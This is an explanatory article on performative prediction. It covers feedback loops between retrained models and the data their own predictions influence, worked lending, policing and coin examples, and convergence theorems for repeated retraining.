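# Performative prediction and feedback loops between retrained models and their environments

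## How a deployed model changes the data it is retrained on

Performative prediction is the area of machine learning that studies predictions that influence what they predict. Credit scores, traffic estimates and video recommendations have this influence, called performativity, because people act on them, whereas a weather forecast does not affect the weather. What people do in response then enters the data that engineers use to build the next version of the model. Engineers usually keep a model up to date by retraining, which means repeatedly fitting a new model to data gathered while the last one was in use, then deploying it. When predictions are performative, retraining creates a feedback loop between the model and its environment, and this loop may stabilize, oscillate or diverge.

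*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) introduces the subject with the example of a bank that estimates an applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate to cover the risk. The high rate makes the loan harder to repay, which raises the risk of default.

Suppose that 6 in 100 applicants of a certain kind default when a bank charges everyone the same rate. A model fitted to those records predicts a risk of 6%. The bank then starts setting rates by predicted risk, and each predicted percentage point adds 0.4 points to the actual risk. The default rate rises to 6 + 0.4 × 6, or 8.4%. After retraining on the new defaults, the model predicts 8.4%, the bank raises rates again, and the default rate reaches 9.36%. With further rounds it approaches 10%, where the prediction matches the default rate it produces and retraining returns the same model. Such a model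 is called performatively stable. It would be accurate when checked against the bank's records, even though four of the ten percentage points come from the bank's pricing.

### Outcomes, features and records

A deployed model can change later data by changing what happens to people, how they present themselves, or which events get recorded.

In the lender's case the outcome itself changes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes two hospital models that can also change outcomes, but in opposite directions. One estimates a patient's chance of dying. A high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the withdrawal can cause the death. This is a self-fulfilling prediction, because the response to it makes the predicted outcome more likely. The other model estimates a patient's chance of returning to hospital soon after discharge. A high estimate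 triggers follow-up care, which may keep the patient at home. This is a self-negating prediction, because the response makes the predicted outcome less likely.

Retraining has different effects in the two hospitals. The deaths seem to confirm the mortality model's estimates, so the next version is likely to repeat them. The readmission model seems wrong, because the patients it flagged did well. If the records omit who received follow-up care, a retrained model may rate similar patients as low-risk. The hospital then stops giving them follow-up care, and readmissions rise again.

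Institutions often want their predictions to be self-negating. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes American school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate in order to help them. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) gives the example of a job centre in Bavaria that assigns training to unemployed people with a high predicted risk of staying unemployed. When such a programme helps someone avoid the predicted outcome, the prediction looks like an error in the data.

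People can also change their features, the facts about them that the model takes as input. Loan applicants who guess what a credit model rewards may change their payment patterns without becoming better able to repay, which weakens the correlation the model relied on. Researchers study this behaviour as strategic classification, and Perdomo and colleagues treat it as a special case of performative prediction. Kehrenberg and colleagues consider it harder to fix than the effect of the interest rate, where a bank could at least try to predict default risk separately for each rate it might charge.

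Strategic applicants bring to mind Goodhart's law, which Kehrenberg and colleagues quote as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Their example is a family that buys books after learning that a model of student success counts the books in a household. Performativity is broader and can occur without anyone gaming the model. If drivers leaving a concert all take the route that a navigation system predicts to be fastest, they will jam it without meaning to manipulate the forecast. A second difference matters more for retraining: a self-fulfilling prediction can look better the more harm it does, as with the mortality model, whereas Goodhart's law describes a measure that gets worse.

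In the remaining case, selective observation, the model's decisions determine which outcomes are recorded but change neither the outcomes nor the features. Fybish and Susnjak again use lenders as an example. A bank learns whether an applicant repays a loan only if it approves the loan, so the next model's training data contain no rejected applicants.

Policing is the best-known case. Suppose two districts have equal crime, and officers record only the offences they come across on patrol. By chance, they recorded 12 offences in the north last year and 10 in the south. A model fitted to these counts ranks the north first, so the police send all their patrols there, and all of this year's recorded offences come from the north. Each time the model is retrained, the north's total has grown and the south's has not, so the gap in the records grows without limit while crime in both districts stays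 the same.

A feedback loop in the recorded data can therefore escalate even if nothing changes in the world. The loop also can't be detected from the data alone, because the missing offences are missing from every later data set too. Detecting it requires checking places where the model did not send patrols. In real cases, both the record and the world change. Perdomo and colleagues point out that patrols may deter crime, and deterrence would lower the true count in the same district where extra patrols raise the recorded one.

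### Drift from outside and change caused by the model

Engineers who watch a deployed model usually notice these mechanisms only as distribution shift, a change in the statistical pattern of the data since they fitted the model. Much of this shift has nothing to do with the model. Fybish and Susnjak call a change exogenous if it comes from outside and would have happened anyway, such as the ageing of a hospital's population. When a triage model alters which patients turn up, and when, the change depends on the model, and they call it endogenous.

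Perdomo and colleagues introduced the distribution map, D(θ), to reason about the second sort. Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and D(θ) is the distribution of data that appears once that model is deployed. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ. In the lender's example, D(θ) changes with θ because a model that predicts 6% and a model that predicts 10% lead to different default rates.

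The map is deliberately abstract. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, that it specifies no mechanism and treats deployment as the only cause of shift. It can therefore cover all three channels, as long as "data" means recorded data. But D(θ) alone cannot distinguish a rise in crime from a rise in patrols. The basic version also has no memory, so the same model deployed in two different years must produce the same distribution in both.

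Real environments drift while models influence them, and the two effects are hard to separate afterwards. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses a model in which the average outcome is a fixed baseline plus a multiple of the prediction, as in the lender's example. The multiple is the strength of the feedback, and a short run of retraining reveals it if nothing else changes. The bank's predictions went from 6 to 8.4 to 9.36, so the second step was 0.4 times the first, and the multiple is 0.4. The paper shows that this ratio no longer isolates the feedback if the baseline or the feedback can vary over time. A worsening economy could produce the same three predictions without any feedback. A history of retraining is therefore weak evidence about cause unless something else is known about the drift.

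In control theory, the engineering discipline that deals with feedback, the plant is the process that somebody wants to steer, and the controller is the device that steers it. A heated room is a plant, and its thermostat is a controller. In lending, the plant is the borrowers and their finances, and the controller is the credit model together with the rule for setting rates. Retraining rebuilds the controller from data that the previous controller helped to produce. An analyst who assumes an exogenous environment, one that behaves the same way whatever the system does, rules out this influence on the data. The assumption matters for hazard analysis, the systematic search for ways a system can cause harm.

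### Can a public forecast be correct?

The worry that a forecast might undo itself is far older than machine learning. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, cites the prophet Jonah, who announced the destruction of Nineveh and was surprised when the inhabitants repented and the city survived. In his 1928 thesis, the economist Oskar Morgenstern, later one of the founders of game theory, argued that any economic forecast published with enough authority would cause economic activity that alters the outcome. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, he concluded that economic theory and statistics alone could not make forecasting possible.

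Twenty years later, the sociologist Robert Merton named the opposite case in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), which describes a fictitious bank that is sound until a rumour of insolvency leads its depositors to withdraw their money and so makes it insolvent. Merton reserved the term for predictions that start out false, a condition that writers on machine learning have mostly dropped, and mentioned the self-negating kind, which he called the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote. He also recognised that the error lasts because the prophet cites the course of events as proof of having been right all along. A bank makes the same mistake when it validates its credit model on defaults caused by its own interest rates.

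Two papers from 1954 addressed Morgenstern's challenge. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) considered prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon considered elections. Both papers concluded that a published forecast could, in principle, influence behaviour and still come true.

Simon's argument can be shown on a graph. A pollster publishes a forecast of a candidate's share of the vote. The forecast leads some voters to support the likely winner and others to support the likely loser, so the actual share depends on the forecast. The graph has the forecast along the bottom and the actual share up the side, both running from 0 to 100%, and the two are equal along the diagonal. A forecast of 0% must lead to a share of 0% or more, so the curve of results starts on or above the diagonal. A forecast of 100% must lead to a share of 100% or less, so the curve ends on or below it.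 If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and a forecast at that point comes true. Mathematicians call this a fixed point. In the lender's example, it is at 10%.

The proof requires that outcomes be bounded and that small changes in the forecast have small effects. It shows that a correct forecast exists, but not how to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster would have to know the whole system of reactions, including how far people will believe the forecast, and so might never find the right number. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that under uncertainty a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

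*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) removes the smoothness condition. It considers predictions that affect outcomes but not features, and allows the forecaster to randomise. An algorithm can then efficiently find calibrated predictions however erratically people respond, as long as outcomes stay within bounds. Calibrated means that, among all cases given a 30% chance, the event happens in about 30%. But Perdomo also proves that perfectly calibrated predictions can be as inaccurate as any available. Suppose an event's probability always equals the published forecast. A forecast of 50% is calibrated but no better than a coin toss, while a forecast of 100% is calibrated and always right. The forecaster who publishes 100% knows no more about the world than the one who publishes 50%, but has made the outcome more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner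 call this steering, as opposed to learning.

Standard machine learning theory assumed a fixed source of data until Perdomo and colleagues published their framework in 2020. They took the word "performative" from the social sciences, where it was already in use. Kehrenberg and colleagues trace that use to the philosophy of language, where to say "I promise" is to make a promise. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner list three differences between the new work and that of the 1950s. The influence now comes from many individual predictions instead of one central forecast, it can act on features as well as outcomes, and researchers don't assume that the model can predict perfectly. Researchers also moved from asking whether a correct forecast exists to asking whether a bank or a platform will arrive at a stable one just by retraining repeatedly.

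### What different kinds of evidence can show

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the population reacts mildly enough and the measure of error has a suitable shape, but no proof can establish that actual borrowers react mildly. Simulations let researchers run a loop for many rounds and vary one thing at a time, but they have to specify how the simulated people respond. The experiments of Perdomo and colleagues are simulations that start from a real data set and model the response. They show how retraining behaves under that response but provide little evidence of how common the response is.

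Field studies of police forces, hospitals and schools observe real responses, but a city or a hospital has only one history, which makes it hard to separate the model's effect from outside drift and selective observation. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that it is simple to check whether a deployed model is stable by collecting current data, refitting, and seeing whether the new model does better on those data. However, the same data generally cannot be used to determine how a different model would have performed once people had reacted to it.

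Experiments on search engines and social feeds can assign users at random to different rankings, which separates the effect of the ranking from changes that would have happened anyway. They usually measure only one cycle of the feedback loop, though, and a modest effect in one cycle could fade or accumulate over later ones. With language models, researchers can run the full loop by training a model on text that an earlier model wrote and repeating the process as often as their resources allow, but these experiments tend to simulate the public's reactions or leave them out.

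Published hazard analyses record what engineers assumed about the environment when they judged a system safe. Checking whether the environment kept behaving that way after deployment requires operating data.

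## Theorems on when retraining converges

In the lender's example, each round of retraining shrank the gap between the bank's forecast and the stable value of 10% to 40% of its previous size, so the forecast converged. Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this result, which gives a condition under which retraining always converges to a stable model. It covers models with many parameters and populations that change their features as well as their outcomes. The results on whether the stable model is a good one are less reassuring.

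### Performative risk, stability and optimality

A loss function measures how wrong a model is on a single case, for instance by squaring the difference between the forecast and the outcome. A model's risk is its average loss over a distribution of cases. Engineers normally choose the model with the lowest risk on the data they have.

When a model changes the data, Perdomo and colleagues judge it by its performative risk instead. This is its average loss on D(θ), the data that its own deployment produces:

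PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on cases drawn from D(θ)

The parameters θ determine both the forecasts and the distribution of cases, but retraining accounts only for their effect on the forecasts. In each round, engineers treat the data from the current model as fixed and pick the parameters with the lowest average loss on that data. This procedure is called repeated risk minimisation, and a performatively stable model is one that it leaves unchanged. A performatively optimal model is one with the lowest performative risk. The two usually differ, but if predictions had no influence on the distribution of cases, both would be the model that ordinary machine learning finds.

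### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with biased coins of two types, X = +1 and X = −1. The model predicts that a coin will land heads with probability 1/2 + θX, while the true probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX, where μ is the coin's own bias and ε measures how strongly the forecast affects the toss. Let μ and ε both be 0.2. The two types are symmetric, so we need to consider only the coins with X = +1.

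Without a model, these coins land heads 70% of the time. A model fitted to such tosses has θ = 0.2 and forecasts 70%. Deploying it raises the true probability of heads to 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 74%, so the next model has θ = 0.24. The next two rounds give θ = 0.248 and θ = 0.2496, and the sequence approaches μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. At that point the model's forecast of 75% matches how often the coins land heads, so retraining no longer changes the model.

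The stable model is not the optimal one. With squared loss, the performative risk works out as

PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

and its lowest point is at μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.333. To see why, it helps to split the loss into two parts. The randomness of the toss contributes p(1 − p), where p is the true probability of heads, and no forecaster can avoid this part. The rest is the square of the gap between the forecast and p.

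| Model | θ | Forecast | True probability | Loss from randomness | Loss from wrong forecast | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.200 | 70.0% | 74.0% | 0.1924 | 0.0016 | 0.1940 |
| Stable | 0.250 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1789 | 0.0044 | 0.1833 |

The optimal model forecasts an 83.3% chance of heads, but the coins land heads 76.7% of the time. It still has the lowest performative risk, because its exaggerated forecast makes the coins more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

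### Steering

This is steering: the model lowers its error by changing the world instead of describing it better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate steering from learning with a simple identity. Let φ be the model now in use and θ a possible replacement. Then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term is the loss θ would have if the data did not change, and learning reduces it. The bracketed term is the change in loss caused by the change in the data, and steering reduces it.

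Suppose the forecaster replaces the stable coin model, which has a performative risk of 0.1875, with the optimal one. On the existing tosses, the new model would have a higher loss, 0.1944, because its predictions are too extreme for them. But deploying it changes the coins, which lowers the loss by 0.0111 to 0.1833. Retraining can't find this improvement because it compares models only on the existing tosses. *Performative Power* (2022) likewise points out that a firm with enough influence over its users, or performative power, can lower its loss by steering them towards more predictable behaviour.

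Performative risk measures only prediction error, so a lender can lower it by making borrowers' behaviour more predictable, whether that helps or harms them. Suppose the lender uses squared loss and counts a default as 1 and a repayment as 0. At the stable forecast of 10%, its performative risk is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. If it forecast no risk for anybody, the default rate would fall to 6% and the performative risk to 0.06, the lowest available. The forecast would be too low, but fewer people would default. If 60% of borrowers would default even without the lender's influence, the lowest performative risk would instead come from a forecast of 100%. Everybody would then default, so the forecast would be exactly right and the performative risk would be zero.

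A bank that wants fewer defaults might add a penalty for them to its loss function. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that such a penalty has no effect on retraining. When the bank refits its model, the defaults in the data have already happened, so the penalty is the same for every model the bank could choose. Retraining therefore leads to the same stable model as it would without the penalty. To benefit from the penalty, the bank has to predict how each model would change the default rate.

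### The convergence theorem

The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues rests on one assumption about the population and two about the loss function.

The population must not react too strongly to small changes in the model. In the theorem, the reaction is measured by the earth mover's distance between two distributions. If each distribution is a heap of earth, this distance is the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other, where work is the amount of earth times how far it travels. The distribution map has sensitivity ε if changing the parameters by one unit never moves the data distribution by more than ε. In the coin example, the sensitivity is the ε in the formula, 0.2.

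The loss must be smooth. Its gradient gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as the parameters change, and engineers use it to reduce the loss when they fit a model. A loss is β-smooth if a one-unit change in a data point, or in the parameters, changes this gradient by at most β. Slightly different data then require only slightly different adjustments to the parameters.

The loss must also be strongly convex in the parameters, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature γ. It therefore has a single lowest point, and its slope grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from that point.

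The theorem combines these numbers in the ratio ρ = εβ/γ. Retraining any two models, each on the data it produces, leaves them at most ρ times as far apart as before. If ρ is below 1, retraining converges from any starting point to a unique stable model, and after t rounds the distance to that model is at most ρᵗ times the original distance. In the coin and lending examples, which use squared loss, β equals γ, so ρ is the strength of the feedback. It is 0.2 for the coins and 0.4 for the lender, which matches the rate at which their gaps shrank.

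Convergence can still be slow. At the theorem's rate, reducing the initial gap to a fiftieth of its size takes 3 rounds if ρ is 0.2, 38 if it is 0.9, and 390 if it is 0.99. At 0.9, a bank that retrains monthly would need more than three years, and the theorem assumes that nothing else changes the data in the meantime. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) constructs a problem on which retraining is as slow as the theorem allows, so no better rate holds in general.

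### Why the gap shrinks

The proof compares two models, A and B, with the models A′ and B′ that retraining produces from them. For models inside the permitted range, and not at its edge, the proof can be explained using slopes. The full proof also covers models at the edge.

B′ is the best fit to B's data, so on those data the average loss has zero slope at B′. A's data differ from B's by at most ε times the distance between A and B. Because the loss is smooth, switching to A's data changes the slope at B′ by at most β times that difference. On A's data, however, the best fit is A′, and strong convexity makes the slope at B′ at least γ times the distance between A′ and B′. Putting these together gives

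γ × distance(A′, B′) ≤ εβ × distance(A, B)

Dividing by γ gives the ratio ρ. The coin example agrees with this. The models with θ = 0.2 and θ = 0.24 produce data that differ by 0.2 × 0.04, or 0.008. For squared loss, β and γ are both 2, so the slope changes by 0.016 and the best fit moves by 0.008, from 0.24 to 0.248.

Strong convexity of the loss keeps successive models close together, while the population's reaction shifts the data and drives them apart. When ρ is below 1, the effect of convexity is stronger, and retraining shrinks the distance between any two models by at least a fixed factor. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, exactly one model is then left unchanged by retraining, and repeated retraining converges to it from any starting model.

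Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a shorter proof that requires the loss to be smooth only with respect to the data. They regard the theorem as a counterpart to the work of Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon in the 1950s. The newer theorem requires stronger conditions than the continuity Simon assumed, but it also gives a procedure for finding a stable model.

### What happens when an assumption fails

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate an abrupt reaction with an example in which the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. A bridge could behave this way if every driver consulted the same traffic service. Everyone would take the bridge and jam it if the service put the chance of a jam below 50%, and otherwise everyone would stay away and leave it clear.

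Suppose the service first forecasts 0. The bridge jams, so the retrained model forecasts 1. Drivers stay away, the bridge is clear, and the next model forecasts 0. The forecasts alternate between 0 and 1 forever, and every one is completely wrong. No stable forecast exists, because any forecast below 1/2 produces an outcome of 1 and any other forecast produces an outcome of 0. On Simon's graph, the curve jumps over the diagonal without touching it. An optimal forecast does exist, as *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) also notes. It is 1/2, which is always wrong by 1/2 and so has a loss of 0.25, compared with 1 in every round of retraining.

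The squared loss in this example satisfies both conditions on the loss function, but no finite ε can bound the drivers' response, because forecasts of 0.499 and 0.5 produce opposite outcomes. Real drivers would have different cut-offs, so a small change in the forecast would change only a few drivers' plans. If congestion also rose gradually with the number of cars, some forecast would be stable. But if drivers reacted strongly enough, retraining could still oscillate around that forecast instead of converging.

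Retraining can also fail to converge when the environment reacts gradually, if the loss is convex but has no curvature. Suppose θ lies between −1 and 1, the outcome y is εθ, and the loss is βyθ, with β and ε positive. The loss is linear in θ, so the best fit is at one end of the range unless y is 0. If θ starts at 0.1, the outcome is slightly positive and the best fit is −1. The outcome then becomes negative and the best fit is +1. Retraining alternates between the two ends forever, however small ε is, even though θ = 0 is a stable model.

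On a fixed distribution, the lack of curvature would only slow the fitting. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that under performativity, each refit lowers the loss on the current data, but deploying the new model shifts the data, which can add an error that grows with the square of the change in the parameters. The reduction from refitting has to outweigh that error, and convexity alone does not ensure that it will. Engineers can supply the missing curvature by adding a penalty on the squared distance between the parameters and some reference point. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for a smooth convex loss, a bounded range of parameters and ε below 1, a suitable penalty makes retraining converge. If ε is small, the resulting model's performative risk is also close to the minimum.

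A loss with a sharp corner can cause similar jumps even if it is strongly convex. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is again εθ, and the parameter alternates between 2 and −1/(2ε). It jumps between 2 and −5 when ε is 0.1 and between 2 and −50 when ε is 0.01, so a weaker reaction makes the swings larger.

The remaining counterexample has a smooth, strongly convex loss, but the feedback is too strong. The loss is squared error and the outcome is 1 + εθ. If ε is 1, retraining from 0 gives 1, 2, 3 and so on, and no stable model exists. If ε is 2, it gives 1, 3, 7, 15, moving further from the stable model at −1. Bounding the parameters prevents this runaway growth, and Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model then exists for any finite ε if the loss is convex and continuous. However, finding that model can be computationally intractable, according to *Stabilizing Performative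 Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026).

These examples show that a guarantee covering all problems needs every assumption. A particular loop may still converge when ρ is much higher than the theorem allows. Miller and colleagues describe outcomes that follow a bell curve with a fixed average μ and a standard deviation of ε times the forecast. With squared loss, ρ equals ε, which can be arbitrarily large. Yet retraining reaches μ in one round and stays there, because the forecast changes only the spread of the outcomes and the best fit depends only on their average. The value of ρ can still be large because sensitivity measures every shift in the data, including shifts that don't affect the fitted model.

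### A simulated credit market

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a simulated credit market. They took 18,357 records from a credit-scoring data set on Kaggle, a data science competition website, and chose them so that 45% were defaults. Each record had ten features, three of which applicants could manipulate: the share of available credit they used, their number of open credit lines and their number of real-estate loans.

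The simulated bank used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability of default. Applicants knew the weights and changed each manipulable feature by −ε times its weight. This response follows from assuming that applicants want the lowest possible risk score and that the effort of changing a feature rises with the square of the change. A larger ε means that changing a feature takes less effort. The bank's model affected applicants' features but not whether they defaulted.

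The researchers added a penalty with γ = 1000/18,357, or about 0.054, to make the loss strongly convex. Since β was at least 2, the theorem guaranteed convergence only for ε below about 0.027. Of the values they tried, only 0.01 met this condition. Retraining nevertheless converged within a few rounds whenever ε was small, and it diverged when ε was large. When they repeated the simulation with two features, both open to manipulation, the parameters oscillated at the larger ε.

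This suggests that the condition is stricter than necessary for such a market, as expected of a guarantee that must cover the worst case. But the simulated applicants all see the weights, react to each new model at once and shift their features by the same amount. Real applicants would have to guess the weights, and some would find their features much harder to change than others.

### Smaller updates, limited samples and neural networks

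The theorem assumes that engineers know the whole distribution and find the exact best fit in each round. In practice they have only samples, and they often adjust a model by gradient descent, which changes the parameters slightly at each step to reduce the loss. Perdomo and colleagues proved that deploying the model after every such step also leads to a stable model, but their proof requires a stricter limit on ε, and they left open whether that limit was necessary.

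Later work, reported by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, showed that gradient steps of a suitable size converge whenever ρ is below 1, though more slowly than full retraining. The gradient measured on the current data differs from the gradient on the stable model's data, but the difference shrinks as the model approaches the stable point. When ρ is below 1, the angle between the two gradients is always less than 90 degrees, so a step never goes directly against the step computed from the stable model's data.

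Retraining can converge even with limited samples. The original guarantee for samples required ρ to be below 1/2 and a number of cases that grew exponentially with the number of variables. In the credit simulation, which has ten features and one outcome, making the permitted error ten times smaller would multiply the required sample by 100 billion. In 2020 Mendler-Dünner and three colleagues proved a much more practical result, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner restate. If ρ is below 1 and the gradients are not too noisy, one new case per update is enough for convergence, and the average squared distance to the stable model falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of updates.

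Engineers who learn from samples must also decide whether to release the model after every update or make many updates on data from the same deployment first. The 2020 work found that frequent deployment worked well when feedback was weak, while waiting led to faster convergence when feedback was strong. Waiting also reduces the number of deployments but requires more data. In a related framework, Khorsandi and colleagues reused old data by fitting each new model to pooled data from the last two deployments, and proved convergence up to a ratio of about 1.155 instead of 1.

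Neural networks pose a different difficulty because their loss is generally not convex in the parameters. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) get around this by noting that people usually react to a model's predictions, not its parameters. They measure how far the data move when the predictions change, and require strong convexity only in the predictions, a condition that squared loss meets for any model. They prove that retraining converges if the data move little enough in response to changes in the predictions.

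Mofakhami and colleagues use a stricter measure of change than the earth mover's distance, and it is finite only if every model produces the same range of possible cases, though in different proportions. Their simulation meets this condition because people who expect a rejection draw new feature values from the original population. The condition fails in the simulation by Perdomo and colleagues, where applicants shift their features to values that were absent from the earlier data. Full convergence also requires that the average of any two available prediction functions is itself available. Otherwise, the theorem guarantees only that retraining gets near a stable model.

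### How far a stable model can be from the optimal one

Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model and an optimal one are at most 2L_zε/γ apart, where L_z is the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit and the model stays the same. Let d be the distance between the two models. On the stable model's data, strong convexity makes the optimal model's loss higher by at least γd²/2. Deploying the optimal model changes the data, and this change must lower its loss by at least that much for it to be optimal. The change can lower the loss by at most L_zεd, so γd²/2 can't exceed L_zεd, which means d is at most 2L_zε/γ.

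In the coin example, with θ between 0 and 1, L_z and γ are both 2 and the bound is 0.4. The actual distance is 0.083. In such cases retraining ends fairly close to the optimum, and Perdomo and colleagues concluded that whenever retraining converges, the resulting model approximately minimises the performative risk.

A year later, two of the same researchers and John Miller constructed a problem in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk of all. The data point is z = εθ and the loss is −βθz + γθ²/2. With β = γ = 1, ε = 0.8 and θ between −10 and 10, the best fit to any z is θ = z, so each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.8. Starting from 5, θ goes to 4, then 3.2, and approaches the stable model at 0, as the convergence theorem predicts for ρ = 0.8.

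The performative risk, however, is (1/2 − 0.8)θ², or −0.3θ². Lower is still better, even when the risk is negative. Each round of retraining raises it, from −7.5 at the start to −4.8 and then −3.07, toward its maximum of 0 at the stable model. The optimal models are at the two ends of the range, where the performative risk is −30. Widening the range can make the difference in risk between the stable and optimal models arbitrarily large.

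This does not contradict the bound. The loss multiplies each data point by θ, so L_z equals the largest permitted θ, which is 10, and the bound is 2 × 10 × 0.8 = 16. The stable and optimal models are 10 apart, which is within the bound, but no permitted model is more than 10 away from 0, so the bound excludes nothing. Widening the range of θ raises L_z in proportion, so the bound remains uninformative. It is useful only when L_zε/γ is small compared with the range of models that an organisation might deploy.

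In this problem, the performative risk is lowest at the stable model when ρ is below 1/2 and highest there when ρ is above 1/2. Miller and colleagues prove more generally that the performative risk is convex when ρ is below 1/2, provided that deploying an intermediate model never produces data that are harder to predict than a mixture of the data from the models on either side. An organisation could then search for the optimum by making small changes and keeping those that reduce the loss. When ρ is between 1/2 and 1, retraining is still certain to converge, but it may converge to the worst model available.

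The stable model can be a poor one even when the performative risk is convex. In the earlier example, the outcomes have a fixed average and a spread that grows with the forecast. If the average is 10 and ε is 1, the stable forecast is 10, which is right on average. The optimal forecast is 5, which is much too low but halves both the spread of the outcomes and the performative risk. Miller and colleagues describe a more extreme case, self-fulfilling predictions, in which the average outcome always matches the forecast. Every model is then stable, so retraining leaves the initial model unchanged. Lower forecasts would give less variable outcomes and smaller errors, but engineers would see no reason in the data to try them.

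To find the model with the lowest performative risk, rather than just a stable one, engineers need to learn how people would react to models that are not yet in use. Miller and colleagues propose deploying a series of randomly chosen models, estimating the population's reaction from the results, and then using that estimate to calculate the best model. When they tested this on the simulated credit market with ε at 100, their method was only slightly less accurate than it was with very weak feedback, while retraining by gradient steps soon stopped improving.

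They also found that the method was more accurate than retraining at ε = 0.0001, and took this as further evidence that stable models perform worse than optimal ones. That inference is doubtful because, at this setting, applicants change a feature by one ten-thousandth of its weight in the model, which is too little to separate the stable model from the optimal one when weights are of ordinary size. The difference in accuracy more probably reflects how close each algorithm had come to its own solution. The result at ε = 100 is more convincing, but the simulation favors the method because features shift in proportion to the model's weights, which is exactly what the method assumes when estimating the reaction.

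## Theorems for strong, delayed and shared influence

The convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues assumes that the population reacts mildly, that small changes in the model have small effects, and that the reaction depends only on the current model. Real populations often don't meet these conditions.

Institutions often act on a prediction only when it crosses a cutoff. Public schools, for example, may give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below one. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* cites data from Wisconsin in which the actual chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff. If many students have nearly the same score, a tiny change in the model can move them all across it.

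People also take time to react. Li and Wai (2021) point out in *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation* that a loan applicant may need months to build up a credit history that suits a new model. And a population often responds to several models together, as when drivers on the same roads follow different navigation apps.

### When people adapt slowly

*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2022) replaces the distribution map with a transition map, which gives the next data distribution as a function of the current model and the previous distribution. The previous distribution reflects the effects of earlier models. Retraining settles when it reaches a stable pair of model and distribution, where the model is the best fit to the distribution and leaves it unchanged.

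Suppose in each round a quarter of the lender's borrowers respond to the current interest rates, while the rest behave as borrowers did in the round before. The default rate then moves only a quarter of the way towards the value it would reach if everybody responded. Starting from 6%, the lender's forecasts go to 6.6%, 7.11% and 7.54%. They still approach 10%, but each round shrinks the gap to 85% of its previous size instead of 40%. Reducing the gap to a fiftieth of its initial size takes 25 rounds instead of 5.

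Slow adaptation can even make retraining converge when it otherwise would not. Suppose each predicted point lowers the outcome by two points, so the prediction is self-negating. If everybody responds at once, each round of retraining doubles the gap and reverses its direction. If only a quarter respond in each round, three quarters of the old gap remains and the response cancels half a gap, leaving a quarter of the original. Slow adaptation does not have this effect on self-fulfilling predictions. If each predicted point raises the outcome by three points, slow adaptation reduces the growth from a factor of 3 per round to 1.5, but the forecasts still diverge.

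In these examples, old behaviour dilutes the response to the new model, but Brown and colleagues give an example in which the past adds to the response. Each outcome is 1 + ε × (last outcome) + ε × (forecast). Retraining sets the forecast equal to the last outcome, so the new outcome is 1 + 2ε × (last outcome). With ε at 0.6, the changes grow by a factor of 1.2 per round and retraining diverges. Without the ε × (last outcome) term, it would converge to 2.5.

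If the forecast stays fixed until the population settles, the outcome moves by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, for each unit of forecast. An engineer who measured the effect one round after changing the model would find only 0.6 and might conclude that the loop was safe.

Brown and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable pair if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the transition map is not too sensitive. Let ε now be the most that the next distribution can move per unit change in either the last distribution or the model. A change in the data moves the best fit by at most β/γ times as much, so the changes shrink to zero if ε(1 + β/γ) is below 1. For squared loss, this means ε must be below 1/2, compared with 1 for a population without memory. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The slow borrowers violate it, because three quarters of their behaviour carries over from one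 round to the next, yet the bank's forecasts converge.

The bank could also leave each model in place until borrowers' behavior settles before retraining. In general, Brown and colleagues guarantee slower convergence, measured in total rounds, for this strategy than for retraining every round. But when they studied groups that learn about a new model at different speeds, the two strategies needed a similar number of rounds, and waiting required fewer retrainings.

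A learner can approach the stable model without waiting for people to finish adjusting to each update, even when it sees one person at a time. Li and Wai study gradient steps taken while applicants are still adjusting to earlier models, so each new case is a biased sample of how people will eventually respond. They prove that the average squared distance to the stable model still falls in inverse proportion to the number of steps. The result requires a strongly convex loss, a limit on how strongly people respond, and carefully chosen step sizes.

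### Why a single stable model can be hard to find

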